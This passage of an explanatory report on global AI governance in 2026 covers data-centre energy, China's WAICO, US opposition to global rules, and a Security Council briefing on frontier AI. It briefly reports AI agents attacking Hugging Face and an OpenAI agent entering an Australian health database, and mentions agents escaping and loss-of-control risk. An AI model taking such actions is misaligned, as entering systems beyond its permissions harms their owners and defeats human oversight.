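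The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they only have to give this information to regulators on request, not publish it. Neither law sets a renewable share for data centres, but a 2023 German law requires larger ones to match half of their yearly electricity with renewables from 2024 and all of it from 2027. Europe already collects much of what Guterres wants disclosed, and its governments could meet part of his request by publishing it.

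In the United States, many developers care most about getting power quickly. Grid connections are slow, so some are planning gas plants at their own sites. Kauf put these projects at a total of 47 gigawatts (GW), but the IEA says satellite images suggest that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

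Developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more gas capacity than the data centre needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. If the IEA's range refers to installed capacity and the average margin is 50 per cent, the plants could supply 90 to 160 TWh a year, or 9 to 17 per cent of projected data-centre demand in 2030. That alone would prevent AI from running entirely on renewable power by then, and the plants could run for decades afterwards. Gas may not even be the fastest choice, since turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

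Companies are also turning to nuclear power. Development Docket reported that conditional agreements with developers of small reactors grew from 25 to 45 GW in about a year. Few of these reactors are likely to be running by 2030, and buyers can still withdraw. Existing nuclear plants can help sooner, but if a data centre buys power that homes already use, another plant has to supply those homes.

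Politics and fuel prices could change these choices. A 2025 American law ends tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. The Hormuz crisis, which disrupted oil and gas supplies in 2026, has led many countries to focus on domestic energy and electrification, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. This gives countries that import gas a reason to build wind and solar farms, but it applies less to the United States, which has plenty of its own gas.

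### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Guterres also said that AI can speed up the energy transition by managing grids, integrating renewables and cutting waste. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, three times the 1,200 TWh of electricity that data centres would use in 2035 under the IEA's main 2025 forecast. The comparison is rough because many of the savings would be in fuel and heat rather than electricity.

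The savings are still only potential, while most of the data centres are already running or under construction. Companies and governments are adopting energy-saving AI more slowly than AI's own energy demand is growing, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to adoption. Utilities also keep much of their data closed, and many machines are not digitally connected.

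Economic growth could also cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that if AI makes economies grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4 per cent higher than without that growth, which is about as large as the possible saving of 3 per cent. Efficiency can also encourage people to use more energy, as when cheaper heating leads a family to keep the house warmer.

A factory can use a small, specialised AI system to cut its fuel bill whether or not another company builds a huge data centre for chatbots. The possible savings are therefore a good reason to pay for specialised systems, but they don't justify running chatbots on coal or gas.

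## Does China's new AI organisation support the UN's work or compete with it?

WAICO has so far done too little to support the UN or to compete with it. China, which proposed the organisation, describes it as a complement to the UN. WAICO's founding agreement fits that description, but several of the organisation's tasks overlap with those of UN bodies. By 9 November 2026, 38 countries had signed the agreement. It takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and China was the first. Until WAICO starts work, China will influence AI in poorer countries mainly through its own projects and the open-weight models its companies publish.

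### From Xi's initiative to a signed agreement

In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, says in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that two of these principles laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN framework.

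Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The conference also released a 13-point plan, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan called the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide, and it backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a month before the General Assembly created them.

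At first, Chinese officials gave the organisation more of a rule-making role. The diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, the state broadcaster CCTV listed capacity-building as the first priority, followed by matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and then support for the UN. The newer emphasis is easier for other governments to accept because they can send people on training courses without changing any laws.

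China is still pursuing rules, however. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) described China's AI diplomacy as moving from infrastructure and technical standards towards the norms and institutions of AI governance. The founding agreement allows for both training and rules.

### What does the agreement commit members to?

WAICO's signatories have accepted broad aims and few firm duties. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who analysed the agreement article by article, lists four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, widening cooperation on fair terms, narrowing the AI divide, and dealing with AI's risks. Like the Global Dialogue, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

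The organisation will have two organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to make a decision. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could carry a decision if all 26 voted. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or any other member.

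He worries that WAICO could start with only three members, and that two of them could then hold a valid meeting. He writes that one vote could carry a decision at such a meeting, but a two-thirds majority would require both members to agree. His broader point still holds, because two governments could adopt the first rules of procedure and the first budget before most signatories had ratified.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The scale sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. The Council still has to settle the details, so China's share of the budget is not yet known. That share could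 matter more than the voting rules, because an organisation that depends on one country's money will find it hard to vote against that country.

Any state can apply to join WAICO, and a member can leave with a year's notice. CCTV reported that membership does not limit cooperation with third parties or put "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's own AI development. Georgia's case supports the claim about third parties. It signed the Council of Europe's human rights convention on AI in September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and signed the WAICO agreement less than two years later. Kenya, a founding member of WAICO, also helped found the international network of AI safety institutes.

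Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles, which no UN body on AI has, but this is speculative. The functions he lists are to "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and standards, and to build consensus on policy. A government could take part in all of this and still regulate AI as it liked.

### Who signed, and who stayed away?

SESEC names 37 signatories, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures:

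| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
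| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that the organisation had 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, but he did not name the newest one. China calls these countries "members", although they will legally become members only when they ratify an agreement that is in force.

The 37 signatories have close to 40 per cent of the world's population, rather than the nearly half given in a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats. China accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population. Even so, the group extends beyond China's closest partners. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa all have substantial ties with Western governments and technology companies.

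As most observers expected, the 37 signatories do not include the United States, any EU member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The absence of many developing countries is more revealing. India, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Argentina did not sign, and neither did most African countries. Official delegations from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), which means that many governments were interested enough to attend but did not sign.

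Few governments have publicly explained their choice. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

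Most explanations of why some countries did not join come from outsiders. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, suggests that India stayed out because of Pakistan's membership and its own interest in European-style regulation, and the Philippines because of its dispute with China in the South China Sea. He could not explain the absence of Thailand, which has close ties with China and whose prime minister attended the conference. He also argues that Ethiopia and Kenya had "little choice" about joining because they owe China so much for infrastructure. That is possible, but he offers no evidence that debt was the deciding factor. Both countries had already nominated centres to the UN's Network of Centres, so they may simply be accepting help with AI from anyone who offers it.

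### What did Xi promise in his keynote?

In his speech on 17 July, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi presented AI first as a source of growth. He encouraged open source and sharing, and asked countries to use AI in both old and new industries. He also said that AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity, and that governments should form a global governance framework based on consensus "at an early date".

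Xi's main offers to developing countries cover the next five years. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and help 30 countries use its MAZU weather-warning system. It will also develop AI application centres with six regional or political groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN. Divided among about 130 developing countries, the training places come to roughly 38 each, or eight a year. That could help a small ministry, but it is too few to affect a country's supply of engineers. China itself is making these offers, and Xi did not say WAICO would run them.

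Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep improving their measures against "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati noted that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She warned that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets human control in China as, in effect, control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

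Xiaomeng Lu, another DigiChina contributor, saw a more substantive change. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to treat the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern but take it more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. She also noted that China still places only modest requirements on such models. The speech therefore gives diplomats a phrase that China and Western governments can both use, but it doesn't yet specify what Chinese developers should test.

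Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a criticism of American limits on technology sales to China. He did not mention human rights. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina considered how his promise of cultural diversity would apply to Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

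### What exactly did Guterres endorse?

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) confirms that Guterres attended the signing on 16 July. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech he praised China's open-source strategy and its rules for data centres.

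China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported stronger support from his meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi later that day. According to its summary, Guterres "fully endorses" the proposals in Xi's keynote and offers UN support to help WAICO play an important role. This is one side's summary of a private meeting, so the ministry may have overstated his support somewhat. Hárs, by contrast, wrote on 18 July that Guterres had avoided explicitly endorsing WAICO. Xinhua's quotation makes that claim hard to defend, although "natural development" is milder than the ministry's wording. None of these accounts mentions UN money, staff or a formal partnership.

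Guterres welcomed WAICO in the same speech in which he warned about "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO's rules are consistent with that warning, since every state may join and the smallest member will apparently have the same vote as China. China's power is harder to reconcile with it, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far stronger AI companies than any other signatory, while 155 UN members have not signed.

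Guterres had practical reasons to be friendly. China supports the two UN bodies on AI and the aim of building capacity in poorer countries, and his programme needs powerful backers. He disagrees with most governments on something, so attending a ceremony does not mean he fully agrees with its host.

Guterres could have welcomed WAICO and also set conditions for it, as he did for AI weather systems in his other Shanghai speech. For example, he could have asked it to share its training plans with the Network of Centres or to let civil society take part. Hárs noted that WAICO's founding agreement was not yet public at its launch, so Guterres was praising an organisation whose rules few people outside the signatory governments had seen. This, and how briefly he addressed human rights that day, made his praise easier for China to use.

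Guterres does not appear to have answered such criticism. His later requests suggest he still sees the UN as the place for global negotiations. In November, he told the Security Council that governments must use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation on AI. Reports of that speech do not mention WAICO.

### A partner for the UN or a rival?

China's case for calling WAICO a partner rests mainly on official statements and the agreement. Wang Yi told Guterres that one of its three purposes was to support the UN's "primary role" in AI. The agreement commits WAICO to convergence with the UN process, and CCTV included carrying out the Global Digital Compact among its priorities. Yet WAICO is independent of the UN, and much of its work would resemble what UN bodies already do:

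| Task in the agreement | Closest UN counterpart | What WAICO could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity-building | The Network of Centres and the proposed Global Fund for AI | Regular contributions from members |
| Matching supply with demand | The "offer sheets" of the Network of Centres | Links to Chinese suppliers |
| Building policy consensus and sharing good practice | The Global Dialogue | A Council that can take decisions by vote |
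| Aligning technical standards | ITU | Joint positions that members could take to ITU |

WAICO's work can overlap with the UN's without competing with it. Eight of the first 14 countries to nominate centres to the UN's Network have also signed the WAICO agreement, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. If WAICO paid for courses and the Network advertised them, both would gain. But a small country might have to choose which meetings to attend, and donors might give to one organisation instead of the other. WAICO has no equivalent of the Scientific Panel, so it has no reason to compete with the UN in providing scientific evidence.

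Kendra Schaefer of DigiChina called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a counterweight to Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI. She also saw it as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. Still, she found it more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, because many countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not help write. She wanted a broader range of countries to join before she would call it a success. The eight countries that signed two weeks later included Georgia, the first from the South Caucasus, but no major economy from outside the original group.

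Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, made the main human rights objection in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He argued that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls information within its borders with little restraint from human rights law. In his view, WAICO can spread this idea without replacing any UN body, by training officials, funding research and helping set standards until China's approach seems normal. Members can then defend that approach in more influential forums. Caster also thinks China prefers UN processes that governments dominate to those that give companies and civil society a larger role.

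The agreement partly supports him. SESEC reports that the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but it does not mention observer status for civil society groups. Companies can donate money. By contrast, companies, academics and civil society all took part in the Global Dialogue. WAICO could still invite them to its working groups, and its first rules of procedure will show whether it intends to.

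Caster's concern about votes is easier to measure. WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and a resolution needs 97 votes if every country votes for or against. The signatories also disagree on many issues. Brazil, for instance, proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in November, while Russia helped to block one. WAICO could give China a dependable audience, but its members may not vote as a bloc.

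Other critics warn of dependence on China. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin compares WAICO, Chinese models and Chinese training to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, which he says created a "debt trap". He expects the "tech trap" to have far greater consequences. The risk is real, but so far any such dependence has come from individual deals between China and its customers, not from WAICO.

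The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a partial precedent for WAICO. According to Hárs, China set up the bank because Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the existing lenders. He considers WAICO a somewhat different case, since no established organisation regulates AI. The bank has financed projects together with the World Bank, which many people had expected it to undermine. But Britain, France and Germany joined the bank at the start and pressed for high lending standards, whereas WAICO has no members of that kind to push for stronger safety testing or human rights protections.

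Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, called WAICO "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. That is the best description for now, because by December the signatories had a founding text and a headquarters city, but WAICO appeared to have published no standards and started no programmes of its own. Magliveras attributes the emergence of such organisations to the UN's weakness. He has a point, because the Global Dialogue cannot negotiate rules, so a government that wants decisions has to look elsewhere.

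### Will China keep its models open?

China's strongest offer to other countries is its open-weight AI models, which don't depend on WAICO. On 16 July, the day of the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Chatham House, it ranked among the top three models in August on the Vals Index, which compares AI performance. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, including repeat downloads.

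Kimi K3 is free to download but would be expensive to run. Stored at four bits each, its parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting those chips for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $470,000. A university in a poor country would get more from one of the smaller Chinese models, or could pay a cloud company for each answer from Kimi K3.

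Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, argues that China gives models away to make open-weight models the world's default. Free models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, and countries that adopt them get used to Chinese technology. But the policy also hurts Chinese developers, who can't charge much extra for models that anyone can copy. Schaefer adds that the models are becoming more expensive to train and more dangerous to release.

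China's policy on open-source AI may change. Chinese government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. Arcesati thought it was unclear whether officials feared unsafe AI or the loss of valuable know-how. Xi supported open source the same summer, which suggests he wasn't ready to give it up, but he did not promise to keep any particular model open. Under the WAICO agreement, members only "encourage" joint work on open source.

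This weakens Guterres's praise of China's open-source strategy as a lasting benefit to developing countries. The benefit depends on decisions that Chinese companies and officials can reverse. If they did, those countries would still have the models they had already downloaded and could turn to other suppliers, including Nvidia, which has released the open-weight Nemotron models.

Restrictions could also make WAICO look much more like a bloc. If China shared its best models with WAICO members but withheld them from most other foreigners, membership would become far more valuable. Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no such privilege, and China has not proposed one. If China kept publishing its models for everyone, a country would have little to lose by staying out of WAICO and getting AI help from the UN, China and the United States.

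## Can global AI governance work if the United States refuses it?

Parts of global AI governance can work without the United States. Other governments can still pay for AI capacity, agree on test methods and require disclosure from companies that sell in their markets. But the United States can keep binding worldwide rules from applying to most leading AI developers, because they are American companies. Although American officials reject any global body with authority over AI, they accept some cooperation, and in September 2026 they agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

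### What exactly does Washington reject?

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, has set out the American position at three international meetings. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Klare quotes the phrase as "centralized control and global governance of AI", which would mean Kratsios objected to any global governance, not only to centralized control. Kratsios made his position clear five months later in New Delhi, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

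Kratsios argued in New Delhi that bureaucracy would keep people from benefiting from AI. In his view, rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies from new competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He warned that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and complained that the Global Dialogue maintains an atmosphere of fear. Safety, equity and the environment are close to the three priorities Guterres named in Shanghai, so the two men disagree about aims as well as institutions.

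The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also objected to "burdensome regulations," vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, Nextgov reported in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

That worry is reasonable. In a world regulator with one vote per country, governments that censor their own citizens would help decide what AI systems may output. But Guterres has not proposed such a regulator, and neither of the UN's new AI bodies can make rules. The argument about protecting established companies is weaker for frontier models, because lawmakers can exempt small developers. California's frontier AI law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

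Several developing countries also want the rules that Kratsios says would isolate them. At the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Panama's foreign minister asked for international regulation to ensure transparency and equal access.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described a more flexible position on 1 June 2026. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. Nextgov reported that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

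### What does it offer other countries instead?

Washington wants other countries to buy American AI and run it themselves. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security tools and applications. Groups of American companies assemble the packages, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. A country that buys one can install it within its borders and use it under its own laws, so American officials present the purchase as a way to gain national control over AI without a global regulator.

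Suppose a health ministry in Kenya bought such a package. It could keep patient records in Nairobi, decide which hospitals use the model and switch it off. But it could not make replacement chips or force the developer to provide the next version of the model, and Washington could refuse an export licence for either.

The State Department runs a related initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that it began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, including the EU and Germany. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. By comparison, 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement at its launch in July, and 38 had signed by November.

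The State Department has so far planned three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Even if all three reached the maximum, the total of $150 million would be a twentieth of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI, and it would pay for moving goods rather than training people.

Some governments take part in more than one of the American, Chinese and UN initiatives. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, although Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the Global Dialogue and El Salvador co-chaired its first session.

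The main weakness of the American offer is that buyers cannot be sure of getting the best models. In 2026 the US government delayed the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Many Pax Silica signatories then sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in the private July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models because American ones were harder to get or too expensive.

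### What happened at the Security Council?

On 23 September 2026, France used its month as president of the Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains France's argument that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter for the Council.

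Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reported. He compared AI to the atom, which he said the international community had also had to regulate. The comparison partly weakens his case, because the United States proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, which opened in 1957, but opposes a global body for AI.

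Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was therefore willing to let the talks continue, provided they gave nobody new powers. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly more bluntly, "There is no global government" (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026).

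China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also asked for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies. His language is close to Guterres's in Shanghai, but China could do everything he proposed without letting foreigners test its unreleased models.

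Russia's position was closer to the American one than the Chinese one. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Under that arrangement, Russia could block any agreement, and companies and civil society would have no formal part in the talks.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 is small enough to negotiate quickly and includes the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so Britain would still have to persuade the United States.

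Liberia, which is an elected member of the Council and has no frontier AI companies, argued that the Council should act before a disaster. Its ambassador warned against both too much regulation and too little. His warning shows that governments outside the AI race do not all want the strictest possible rules.

### What did the AI companies ask for?

Executives from three American AI companies also briefed the Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for governments and experts to share information about new threats.

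Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and a warning system for serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

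Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what an AI agent did, so outsiders could learn from an attack. He also told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, Reuters reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he wanted it to spread faster in the Global South, according to allAfrica.

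Much of this matches what Guterres has asked for, and it weakens the American argument that frontier safety rules are an obstacle imposed on industry from outside. But the executives have their own interests. Common standards would also apply to their competitors and could spare them from meeting dozens of national ones. Delangue's company benefits when developers share models openly. Governments could meet all of the executives' specific requests through ordinary agreements with one another, without a UN regulator.

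Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, disputed the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. He called for governments to license frontier AI. This is a much stronger measure than common tests because a company would need permission to proceed. The companies could also do some of what they asked for, such as publishing agent traces after an incident, without waiting for governments.

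### Which narrower arrangements are forming?

Three arrangements took shape in the autumn of 2026 outside the UN:

| Arrangement | Members | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | The two governments | A channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits | A political commitment with no published penalties |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, by Emmanuel Macron's count | Principles on AI security | Voluntary, though Macron wants to tie it to market access |
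| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The Trump administration and American technology companies | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary |

The US–China channel for AI risk notification took shape quickly in public. On 21 September, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's top two AI powers. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel during Xi's visit to Washington, and both governments had announced it by 26 September.

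The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are a few sentences long and almost identical. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the talks are not limited to future systems. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments without further detail.

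On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a two-country version of the common testing Guterres wants. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

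A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The press has compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which started with a much more precise agreement. American and Soviet negotiators specified the type of equipment and the route of the cable, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

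An AI channel also depends more on private companies. A government usually knows when it has launched a missile, but it may not know that a company's agent has escaped until the company tells it. Even then, officials would have to judge whether the event was serious enough to report. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. But it quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

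Less is public about the Paris Call. Macron gave the number of signatories in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, but allAfrica's report neither names them nor lists the principles. His most important idea was to require companies to accept the principles before they can sell AI in a market. France could not easily impose this alone, because the EU sets the main rules for AI in its single market. The EU could impose it by changing its law, but Washington would probably object. Helberg had already warned in Brussels in April that European regulation was driving American companies away.

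Trump and technology executives signed the White House accord on 29 September, a week after his speech to the General Assembly. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all of them.

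The accord could make American models safer for everyone who uses them. But other governments have no say in the standards, and nothing announced so far gives them a right to see the audits. Because the accord is voluntary, a later president or a company under commercial pressure could easily abandon it.

The US government has another source of information that most countries lack. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to give it up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Officials select those models through a classified process, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. The US government is therefore building its own oversight of frontier AI while opposing global oversight.

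### Should everyone make the rules, or only a few?

The best argument for including every country is that AI can harm countries that had no part in building it. On the day of the Council briefing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. Australia learned of this only months later, according to a headline in The News International. A warning channel between the United States and China would not have required anyone to tell Australia. Since Australia is a close American ally, countries such as Liberia or Barbados could expect to wait at least as long.

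Countries without AI companies also have interests that producers may overlook. At the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. He said the continent refused to become "a lab rat" for new technologies. A group of AI producers would have little reason to pay for tests in African languages or to consider how an attack would affect a country with one large bank.

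Guterres argues from legitimacy. He said in Bridgetown that the UN should lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. Governments may be more willing to enforce rules they helped write. But legitimacy does not give UN officials access to unreleased models, and Guterres admitted that institutions created after the Second World War are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to companies.

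Small groups of governments have an advantage in speed and expertise. UN members took almost a year to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, since American and Chinese developers released 80 of the 95 models that Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025. Both governments also have specialists who can judge whether the other is keeping its promises.

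But the United States and China agreed on their channel quickly partly because it commits them to so little. Such channels can also fail when they are most needed. In August 2022, China suspended several military and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Most of the military talks did not resume until after a summit in November 2023. An agreement with more members would not have prevented the quarrel, but the other members could have kept passing on warnings.

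Small groups may also write rules that protect their own lead. The United States and China could agree to deny everyone else access to dangerous models. That might reduce the risk of an attack, but it might also make other countries more dependent on the two. Delangue warned the Council about this kind of "asymmetry" between a few countries or companies and everyone else.

The most realistic plan is to let small groups work out the technical details and use the UN to extend the results to other countries. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as a serious incident, UN members could adopt the same definition and add a duty to warn any affected country. One participant in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised said the UN's best role was to coordinate existing institutions. That would work only if the smaller groups shared their results, which neither Washington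 nor Beijing has promised to do. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not leading on AI but has not yet been excluded.

### Have global rules worked without a major power before?

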